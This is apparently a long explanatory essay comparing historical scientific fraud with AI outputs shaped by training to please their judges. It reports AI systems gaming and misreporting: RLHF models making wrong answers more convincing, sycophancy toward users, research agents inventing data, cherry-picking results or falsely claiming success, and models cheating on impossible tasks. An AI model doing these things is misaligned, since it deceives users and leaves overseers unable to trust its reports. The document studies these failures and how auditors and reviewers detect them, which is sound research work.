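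| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Judges' approval of all outputs rose by 6 to 14 points, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The judges put as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

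Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to see through. In one, the model began by defending answer A and ended up defending B. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more believable. In one case the model made up economic statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests a judge had written. When the researchers instead rewarded correct outputs, the model became more accurate and misled the judges far less.

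The researchers also tried a *probe*, a small classifier that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this experiment. They recall that they first saw it as a clear demonstration of ideas that AI safety researchers had held for some time. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they explain why they changed their minds.

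They reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model and at first got a similar result: scores rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Wen and colleagues' starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

A possible explanation is in the code, which cut the text to 482 tokens during training, although the model could have read 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle each question. The passages were insufficient in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for this check because it could answer more than 90% of the questions from the full passages.

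The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so they could score the argument only on how plausible it sounded. The language model usually had too little text to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to identify it. The situation was much like that of a question too hard for the model, where training can only make errors more convincing.

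In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of its result.

They then repeated the reading experiment, giving both models access to the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. In new instructions, they told the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

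This is strong evidence that the original set-up prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. It is less clear why the reward hacking disappeared. Chandna and colleagues attribute its disappearance entirely to restoring the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the new instructions may therefore have been enough to stop the reward hacking.

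They also tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. Nobody has measured how often people accept the 28% of answers that a model with 72% accuracy gets wrong. In the example with made-up scores above, the model became more accurate while its remaining errors became more convincing.

The forum version of the critique, posted in December 2025, ends with a reply from the original researchers. They said that the weaknesses in the reward models were part of the design. They had withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They added that popular training software commonly shortens text, although the largest companies may be able to avoid this. They stood by their description of the result as unintended because they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so, but they accepted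 that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these design choices. The researchers said they were following an earlier study, but in that study judges without the full text had other help, such as a debate between two models and a tool that verified quotations.

Nobody alleges misconduct, and critics found the problems by reading the code that the researchers had published. But the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted Wen and colleagues' paper for 2025 with these flaws. Many in the field expected the paper's result, though a single case cannot show whether the reviewers would have looked harder at a surprising one. They might have missed the flaws anyway, since finding them meant reading the code and nothing in the paper suggested a problem.

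The human data still show that judges accepted more errors from a model trained this way, but they are weak evidence about what happens when developers give both models the full text. Other evidence supports the original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased vague wording, unverified claims and true statements used to mislead. Fluri later argued with Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), that many studies of such behaviour need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

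### Changing only the user's opinion

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's views. It is easier to test for than convincing errors in general, because researchers can ask the same question twice and change only what the user claims to believe. Rupp similarly changed what he reported in response to Einstein's letters, but nobody could compare those reports with what he would have sent to a physicist who expected the opposite.

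One common test asks a model a neutral question, then asks it again with a remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X is wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without the remark and 65 with it. If 20 correct answers became wrong and 5 wrong answers became correct, the remark reversed a quarter of the correct answers, although accuracy fell by only 15 points.

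A model that changes its answer may be unstable rather than sycophantic, so researchers need to rule out other reasons for the change. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which asking "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers, although the question suggests no alternative. Formatting changes that keep the meaning intact have shifted accuracy by as much as 76 points. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares answers given with no opinion, a correct opinion and a wrong one, and counts changes in each direction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) first drops any question that the model gets wrong when the answer options swap places, which removes many lucky guesses.

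Some change in a model's answer is also reasonable, since a user's opinion can be evidence, especially if the user is an expert. But if two users with opposite opinions get opposite answers to a factual question, at least one answer is wrong, and researchers can tell without knowing which. The test cannot detect a mistake that the model makes whatever the user believes, such as a popular misconception that it repeats to everyone.

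In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user with strong views and asked for their opinions on the same issues. The models tended to repeat the user's views. Sharma and colleagues later found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and found that human raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness. Many researchers concluded that training on human preferences was the main cause.

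### The GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew

A failure at OpenAI seemed to confirm this. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

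OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the company also said ChatGPT's memory feature had made the problem worse.

OpenAI's usual evaluations found no problem, but none of them tested specifically for sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that OpenAI released it because users liked it in trials comparing it with the old version. The testers were making a different kind of judgement, whereas the trials measured much the same kind of approval that the model had just been trained on, so the trials were unlikely to reveal that it had become too eager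 to please.

### Measurements from 2026

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. It used three small models whose developers had released copies from each stage. A model first learns to predict ordinary text, then learns from example answers, and finally trains on human or automated preferences. The figures are the percentages of responses that were sycophantic just before and just after preference training.

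| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which was therefore not the main cause, at least for these models.

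Large commercial models may differ. These three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their developers trained them directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Human approval could also have influenced them earlier in training, because developers choose example answers they like, and some of those may come from other models already trained on preferences.

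*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined how often raters prefer the more agreeable answer. In one large collection of ratings, they preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in data from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in a third collection. Some of this preference was justified, because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena data and slightly negative in the third collection, so the gap depends heavily on who rates the answers and what they are asked to do.

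A weak preference among raters can have a large effect if developers optimize for it strongly enough. Suppose a model initially agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and agreeing scores 0.2 higher than correcting the mistake, which means about 55% of raters prefer it. By the formula Shapira and colleagues use, the model will agree 55% of the time if β, the strength of optimization, is 1, but 88% of the time if β is 10.

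Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. Training with a single reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy on most questions while increasing it on a large minority.

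Information about the user can also increase inappropriate agreement, even without further training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised such agreement by about 7 points.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 102 models from 17 companies on 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each model was given every decision twice, with the user leaning in opposite directions. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The newest models were no better or worse than those from 2024.

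Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,500 people make such decisions, some after talking to a chatbot that was about as sycophantic as the average model. The advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers surveyed expected it to push them further apart. This was apparently because even a flattering chatbot gave people useful information and they allowed for some flattery. When the economists made the chatbot more sycophantic, the effect nearly vanished, and people found the chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable.

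## AI agents that write research papers

When an AI system does its own research, most of the work behind the paper stays in files that few people open. Researchers who opened them have repeatedly found that the papers described experiments the system had run differently or never run.

### From idea to manuscript

The best-known system is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It does research in machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

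A language model proposes ideas with plans for testing them, searches a database of published papers and drops any idea that is too similar to existing work. It then writes code and runs the experiments. In the system's first version, the model modifies a program supplied by a person. In the newer version, it writes its own program, tries many variants and builds each stage on the best-performing variant from the previous stage. It takes notes after each experiment, then uses them and the graphs to fill in a conference template section by section. A separate AI reviewer scores the finished paper.

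Several of these steps can make the paper differ from the work it describes. The code may not implement the idea, and the notes may misdescribe what the code did. If the notes leave something out, the model can fill the gap with a plausible sentence. Because the system keeps the best variants, a reader may never learn how many others it tried.

The developers submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some papers came from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned. They had chosen the three from a larger number, partly by checking that the code ran and did what the idea required, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of the system's unfiltered papers. Their own researchers thought none of the three would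 meet the standard of the main conference.

### When the paper and the code disagree

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the first version of the AI Scientist. They gave it a simple program for recommending films, two ideas for making such programs use less energy, and GPT-4o as its language model. The system added ten ideas of its own. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. It wrote papers about the other seven, and four of the papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

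One experiment concerned cross-validation, which estimates a model's performance by training and testing it several times on different parts of the data. The plan was to compare two, three, four and five rounds, but the code used two every time, and the system never reran the standard method. Its results made the shortened method look better than the standard one. Beel and colleagues point out that this is impossible, since the shortened method can save energy but not improve performance. Another paper claimed to have saved energy because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although the program used more memory.

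The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed their most serious flaws. It also rejected nine of ten papers by human researchers, including four of the five that a conference had accepted, so its rejections were weak evidence that a paper was bad.

Seven papers are too few to give a reliable rate. Four out of seven is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 90%. The experiments also used one dataset, one starting program and a language model from May 2024.

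Other tests of early systems found similar problems. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), people checked papers that two research agents had written on ten tasks. Faked results and misdescribed methods each appeared in more than half of the tasks, and nearly every paper by the newer AI Scientist had both. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes papers that reported side experiments the system had never run, although its developers had told it not to include any. The developers warn that reviewers may miss these inventions because they tend to appear in supporting analyses rather than the main results.

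### The manuscript alone or the full record

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested the newer AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory, on sorting rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They invented the task so that it could not have been in the models' training data. In one experiment, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score meant something was wrong.

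An earlier version of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), lists the scores from 20 runs of The AI Scientist, including three of 100% and one of 97%. In the suspicious runs, the system had used only part of the data it received or had generated a new dataset, without looking at the test answers. Its papers did not always mention what it had done with the data.

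Both systems also let test scores influence which experiment they reported. Suppose ten methods are each right 70% of the time, and a researcher tries each on a separate set of 1,000 examples. By luck alone, the best score will be about 72%, and a paper that reports only that score will overstate the method's accuracy. To test whether the systems selected results this way, Luo and colleagues gave each one five candidate sets of results, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the best training results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist never chose the candidate with the worst training results before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards.

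Luo and colleagues then asked how much of this an auditor could detect. They assembled cases to test for four flaws: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing measures of success and reporting results selectively. Half the cases contained the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. An AI auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it read only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs, intermediate outputs and code.

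An auditor with 81.5% accuracy might, for example, catch 80% of flawed papers and wrongly flag 17% of sound ones. If 10% of submissions are flawed, about 2.6% of the papers it passes will be flawed, compared with about 9% for an auditor with 53.7% accuracy. But even with the full record, roughly two thirds of the papers the better auditor flags would be sound, so someone would have to recheck every flagged paper.

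These figures do not measure how often AI-written papers are flawed, because the researchers chose the proportion of flawed papers. They also inserted some of the flaws themselves, since the two systems rarely or never committed them. The figures do not measure how well human reviewers would do either. In the earlier version, the auditor's instructions named the flaw to look for, and when the researchers inserted a leak of test data into the code, they altered the logs to match, so the auditor could find evidence of it there. A system that left such steps out of its logs would be harder to audit, as Schön's work was after he deleted his raw data.

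### Tasks that nobody could finish honestly

In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) tested what models do when they cannot complete a research task honestly. They wrote 33 assignments, each with a hidden obstacle, such as a data file with column headings but no data. The right response was to stop and explain the problem. They gave every assignment to seven models, 231 runs in total, and checked the reports and the record of each run by hand.

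The widely quoted result, that 34.2% of the runs had an integrity problem, combines two kinds of outcome. In 15.6% of runs, the researchers found outright misconduct, such as inventing data without saying so. In the other 18.6%, they considered the work poor or incomplete but not misconduct. They found misconduct in one of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's 33 runs, two of GPT 5.2's and 12 of Kimi 2.5 Pro's.

In one case, Claude received an empty file of sensor readings. It reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave average temperatures and vibration levels for machines that did not exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. In another, a retailer had set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so higher advertising partly reflected earlier sales. In a code comment that a reader of the report would not have seen, Gemini mentioned a method that might deal with this.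 It then used a simpler method and reported that advertising returned about 1,099%.

The instructions explain much of the concealment, because they forbade the model to stop, ask for clarification or declare failure before finishing the report. Yang and colleagues repeated the three missing-data assignments three times with each model, with and without these instructions.

| Outcome in 63 runs | With the orders | Without them |
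|---|---|---|
| Completed with made-up data | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Made up data without disclosing it | 20.6% | 3.2% |

Without pressure to finish, the models still often made up data, but they nearly always said so. The paper also states that every model made up data in all three assignments, but its own counts do not support this.

The 34.2% therefore comes from assignments that the researchers designed to tempt the models, under orders that ruled out the honest answer. Most ordinary research tasks can be finished honestly. If an obstacle prevented this in one task in 20, and models responded with misconduct 15.6% of the time, misconduct would occur in about 0.8% of tasks, but a project with 20 tasks would have about a 15% chance of at least one case. Nobody has measured how common these obstacles are. The benchmark also has only three assignments for each kind of misconduct, and the researchers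 did not check how well their own judgements agreed.

### AI reviewers and fabricated papers

Conferences receive more papers than they can review carefully, and some reviewers now use AI to help. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens if AI does all the reviewing. One AI agent wrote papers about experiments that had never taken place, and three AI models reviewed them. The researchers set the passing score so that the AI reviewers would accept about 32% of real submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, the same share the conference accepted.

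At that score, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the agent had written them. At a more lenient score, the highest rate was 82%. So the fabricated papers passed at least as often as real ones. If 10% of submissions were fabricated and passed 67% of the time, while the others passed 32% of the time, about 19% of the accepted papers would be fabricated, compared with about 10% of papers picked at random from the submissions.

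The reviewers sometimes raised concerns about a paper's integrity and accepted it anyway. OpenAI's o3 raised these concerns more often than the other two models, but still gave a passing score to between a quarter and a half of the papers it flagged. Jiang and colleagues then gave the reviewers a mixture of real and fabricated papers and told them to look specifically for fabrication. The share of papers flagged rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. When required to classify papers as real or fabricated, the models were right between 45% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

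The three reviewers were older models that read only the paper and could not run code or ask for data, so a newer reviewer with access to the files might do much better. But the agent that wrote the papers never saw the reviews, whereas Schön and Rupp could revise their work after each objection.

The AI Scientist's own reviewer is lenient too. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of a real conference, using papers too recent for the model to have seen in training. Averaged over accepted and rejected papers, it agreed with the conference about 66% of the time, the same as a second committee of human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But the AI reviewer tended to err by accepting papers the conference had rejected, while the human committee tended to err the other way.

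| Reviewer | Accepted papers the conference had rejected | Rejected papers the conference had accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 17% | 52% |
| AI reviewer | 52% | 17% |

Lu and colleagues used this reviewer to show that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer language models. The trend is clear, and newer models probably produce better research. But the reviewer reads only the paper, so its scores would also rise if newer models were better at making weak research look convincing.

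### Reviewers who had already studied the question

In an August 2026 study, human experts were much harder to persuade. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two teams' papers, which had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and money for computing. Each team then reviewed the agent's paper on its question as if for the conference.

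The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the programming without help and had started with ideas close to the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated, gave up on the most ambitious ideas within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. The reviewers complained that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

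These readers had spent months on the same question. They knew which data would answer it and which approaches had failed, and they had agreed to spend much longer on one paper than a conference reviewer can. A reviewer may have a few hours and no particular knowledge of the problem, and NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them.

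The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the papers plainly poor. Such reviewers might still miss fabrication. They rejected these papers for weaknesses that an expert could see on the page, and a paper with well-chosen invented data might have no visible weaknesses. Einstein also knew the theory behind Rupp's experiments better than anyone, but unlike these authors, he had never tried to do the work himself.

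The agents could also consult AI reviewers. Through dozens of revisions, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. So AI reviewers are not always lenient. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same approach. Unlike Rupp, whose numbers improved with each of Einstein's letters, these agents failed to turn criticism into a convincing paper.

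Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test more papers with that model and with Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. Two rejected papers are too little evidence of a lasting limit on what agents can do, especially as the agents managed the engineering and failed on judgement. If newer models show better judgement, their papers will be harder to reject on a first reading, and reviewers will depend more on the files behind the papers.

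### A game between authors and reviewers

All these studies hold either the authors or the reviewers fixed, but in practice each group responds to the other. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a mathematical model of this interaction. Unlike Smaldino and McElreath's model of careless laboratories, it includes reviewers who change how they work.

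Authors choose between *acceptance-oriented* research, planned around what reviewers reward, and *exploratory* research, which takes more resources and may not impress anyone. Reviewers choose between *careful* assessment, which means checking the important claims, and *proxy* assessment, which relies on quick signs of quality such as polish or a familiar structure. Authors and reviewers may use AI whichever option they choose. Over time, people in each group switch to the option that is bringing greater rewards.

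In Liu and colleagues' example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 and exploratory work costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, while proxy reviewers accept 65% and 45%, respectively. An author can expect the following payoffs.

| Author's choice | If all reviewers are careful | If all reviewers use proxies |
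|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

If a share *y* of reviews use proxies, work aimed at acceptance has an advantage of −0.1 + 0.4*y*. This is positive once *y* exceeds 25%, so authors start switching to such work while most reviews are still careful.

Papers written to get accepted take little work to produce, so when more authors write them, reviewers have more to review and shortcuts save more time. If a share *x* of authors write such papers, a reviewer gains −0.2 + 0.4*x* by using proxies, which is positive once *x* exceeds 50%.

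Suppose 40% of authors do acceptance-oriented work and 20% of reviews use proxies. Both shares are below their thresholds, so both fall towards zero. If they start above their thresholds, at 60% and 30%, both rise towards 100% under the same rules. Either outcome is stable because nobody gains by changing alone. A careful reviewer among proxy reviewers does extra work for little reward, and proxy reviewers usually reject exploratory authors. When only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on the exact starting shares and on which group changes faster.

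Both outcomes produce 0.65 accepted papers per submission, so someone counting publications would notice no difference. If an exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one is worth 0.6, the value per submission falls from 0.65 in the first outcome to 0.39 in the second. This loss depends on the assumed values. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2, the second outcome would be better for science.

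Liu and colleagues stress that their model is not a forecast. They chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from any conference, and time in the model does not correspond to months or years. Real authors and reviewers also have more than two options. If the number of papers a conference can accept is limited, the model can settle on careful reviewing with a minority of acceptance-oriented authors.

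The model helps show which changes would matter. If AI let authors write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time they now need for one exploratory paper, they would earn 0.70 instead of 0.45 even when every reviewer was careful, and the good outcome would no longer be stable. In the original example, audits alone could end the bad outcome only if more than 75% of submissions received an independent careful review. A smaller programme could fail completely once the habits had set in. A temporary reward for careful reviewing could work, but only if it lasted until enough authors and reviewers had changed their habits. If claims were easier to check, as formal mathematical proofs already are with computers, a growing number of papers would be less likely to lead to careless reviewing.

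## How far the comparison between fraud and AI holds

The comparison between fraud and AI amounts to a short argument.

1. The frauds passed review because their makers had fitted them to the people judging them.
2. Training and selection also fit some AI outputs to the people judging them.
3. So people who review those outputs should expect similar failures.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is only partly true. Rupp kept changing his numbers until Einstein accepted them, and Stapel worked from tables of the results his partners expected. But Fujii went on publishing for years after specialists openly doubted his results, partly by moving to journals in other fields. Trust and missing records also protected Schön and Stapel.

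The invented antibiotic trial gives a rough idea of how much matching reviewers' expectations helps a paper. A positive result raised the flawed paper's approval rate from 80% to 97%, so most reviewers would have approved it without one.

Economists have a simple model for the second premise. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed why employees have an incentive to agree with their supervisors. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a version in which a boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can produce a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. If the employee's work points to 100 but he suspects that the boss believes 80, he will earn more by reporting 90 than 100. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give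 up incentive pay so that employees stay honest.

People who rate AI answers they cannot check are in the boss's position. When answers can be checked, as when a computer verifies a proof, developers can reward correct ones directly, so the second premise covers only part of what AI produces. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI agents on reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, measuring progress with public benchmarks and automated auditing tools. It warns that the agents' success may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that even these measures are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

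In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss research of that harder kind. Their main example is judging whether the next AI model is safe, which involves deciding how far test results from weaker models apply to a stronger one. This task has no clear criteria for a good answer, and human judgement on it is systematically unreliable. They argue that agents trained on human feedback could produce convincing but badly mistaken evidence of safety, though they have not measured how often this would happen.

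If both premises are true, the conclusion follows whether or not AI systems resemble fraudsters. The value of a check depends on how often bad work passes compared with good work, whoever made it. The historical cases show that even leading experts pass bad work of this kind, but they do not show how often reviewers of AI outputs will.

### Goodstein's three conditions

Goodstein (2002), in *Scientific Misconduct*, listed three conditions he found in every fraud he examined. The scientists were under career pressure. They knew, or thought they knew, what result proper work would give. They worked in fields where nobody expects individual experiments to reproduce precisely.

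Goodstein wrote this months before the verdict on Schön, when he believed that scientists who faked data almost always worked in biomedicine, where no two organisms respond in quite the same way. Schön was a physicist, but Goodstein thought his own theory had survived because results in Schön's field depended so heavily on the sample. The conditions fit some of the cases in this reference better than others.

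| Maker | Career pressure | Belief in the answer | Hard to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piltdown forger (probably Dawson) | An amateur who wanted recognition | Possible | A unique find |
| Rupp | A young physicist | Einstein had told him the prediction | Difficult beams and faint light |
| Fujii | Unclear | The drug worked, but less well than he reported | Patients vary |
| Schön | His laboratory was losing staff | He said he believed it | Results depended on the sample |
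| Stapel | Already a professor, but ambitious | He said his results were the logical ones | Effects often vanished |
| Toner-Rodgers, if he invented the data | A doctoral student | Unknown | Nobody else had the company's data |

Goodstein admits that nearly all scientists are under career pressure, so it distinguishes hardly anyone. He also says that all three conditions are often present without fraud. If nine in ten honest scientists met them, meeting them would raise the odds of fraud by only about 11%. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) cites a 1992 report that also suggested poor oversight, inadequate training and commercial conflicts of interest as possible causes, and did not judge which causes mattered most.

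Goodstein's claim about belief is the most doubtful. He suggested that even the Piltdown forger might have been trying to support what he took to be the truth, which is hard to reconcile with the at least 38 forgeries that De Groote attributes to Dawson. Schön wrote after the investigation that others would reproduce his results, but a man accused of fraud has good reason to write that. If Goodstein is right, appealing to scientists' love of truth may not prevent fraud. Bright (2017) argues in *On fraud* that a sincere desire to spread the truth may well lead to more fraud. But a fabricator can pass review by knowing what the overseer believes, even if he doesn't believe it himself.

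Training puts a language model under something like career pressure, because it favours whatever wins approval. Difficult tasks can add to that pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Models can also learn what their judges expect, either from published papers or from the user's own words. Goodstein's condition about reproducibility applies least well to AI, because anyone with the code and data can repeat most experiments that run entirely on a computer.

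### A model need not intend to deceive

Goodstein defines fraud as serious misconduct with intent to deceive, and a trained AI model need not have such intent. But bad methods can also spread among honest people, as they do in Smaldino and McElreath's model of competing laboratories (*The natural selection of bad science*, 2016). Having the laboratories repeat each other's studies slows the spread but does not stop it.

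For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Average power to detect small effects was only 24%, and it did not improve between 1960 and 2011, even though a widely cited 1962 paper had drawn attention to the problem. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since small studies are also cheaper and easier to run.

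An experiment in *Machine Bullshit* compared an AI model's claims with the information it had been given. The model acted as an assistant in a simulated shop, helping customers who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers changed only the information about the cheapest product, and counted how often the model claimed that this product had the feature. These are the results for Llama 3, a small model from Meta.

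| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had made the model less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. US government rules adopted in 2000 treat fabrication as misconduct if the scientist acts knowingly or with "reckless disregard for the truth", and reckless disregard seems closer to what this model did. The training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, so other kinds of RLHF may have a smaller effect.

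Intent makes more difference once someone becomes suspicious. Schön had deleted his data, Rupp secretly changed a focal length in the page proofs, and Stapel intimidated a researcher who wanted to see files. A model that is not trying to deceive anyone will not try to protect its mistakes like this. But if its developers add a new check to its training, they will select for whatever passes that check, including errors it misses.

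### The frauds nobody caught

We know only about the frauds that somebody caught, and those best fitted to their judges' expectations may still be in the literature. According to the BMJ's *Time to assume that health research is fraudulent until proven otherwise?* (2021), journals have retracted about 0.04% of biomedical studies. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* cites an estimate that about 2% of researchers have been involved in misconduct. The first figure counts studies and the second counts researchers, but if those 2% published as much as their colleagues and faked a tenth of their papers, 0.2% of all papers would be fake, five times the share retracted for any reason.

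Trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* show how much detection depends on access to patient-level data. In the sample that Bramley and colleagues studied, all 35 trials bad enough to retract were among the 138 with such data. If the same proportion of the other 71 trials were that bad, about 18 more went unnoticed, although the two groups came from a different mix of countries. Carlisle sometimes found more false data when he looked at a spreadsheet again, so he knows that he missed some. Of the trials in which he found false data, 24 were later published, including 15 he considered fatally flawed.

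Comparisons of retracted papers with other papers have the same limitation. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compared 50 trial reports of each kind and found a median of four discrepancies in the retracted reports and zero in the others. Unreliable researchers may make more mistakes, or those who make mistakes may be easier to catch. *Falsified papers in high-impact journals were slow to retract* (2008) found that 63 papers retracted over alleged falsification closely resembled others in the same journals in funding, field, number of authors and early citations.

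Suppose there are 100 frauds well fitted to their judges' expectations and 100 clumsy ones, and investigators catch five of the well-fitted frauds and 50 of the clumsy ones. Well-fitted frauds then make up 9% of the known cases and 66% of the undetected ones. Someone who studied only the known cases would underestimate how much fitting a fraud to expectations helps it escape detection, and overestimate how well the checks work.

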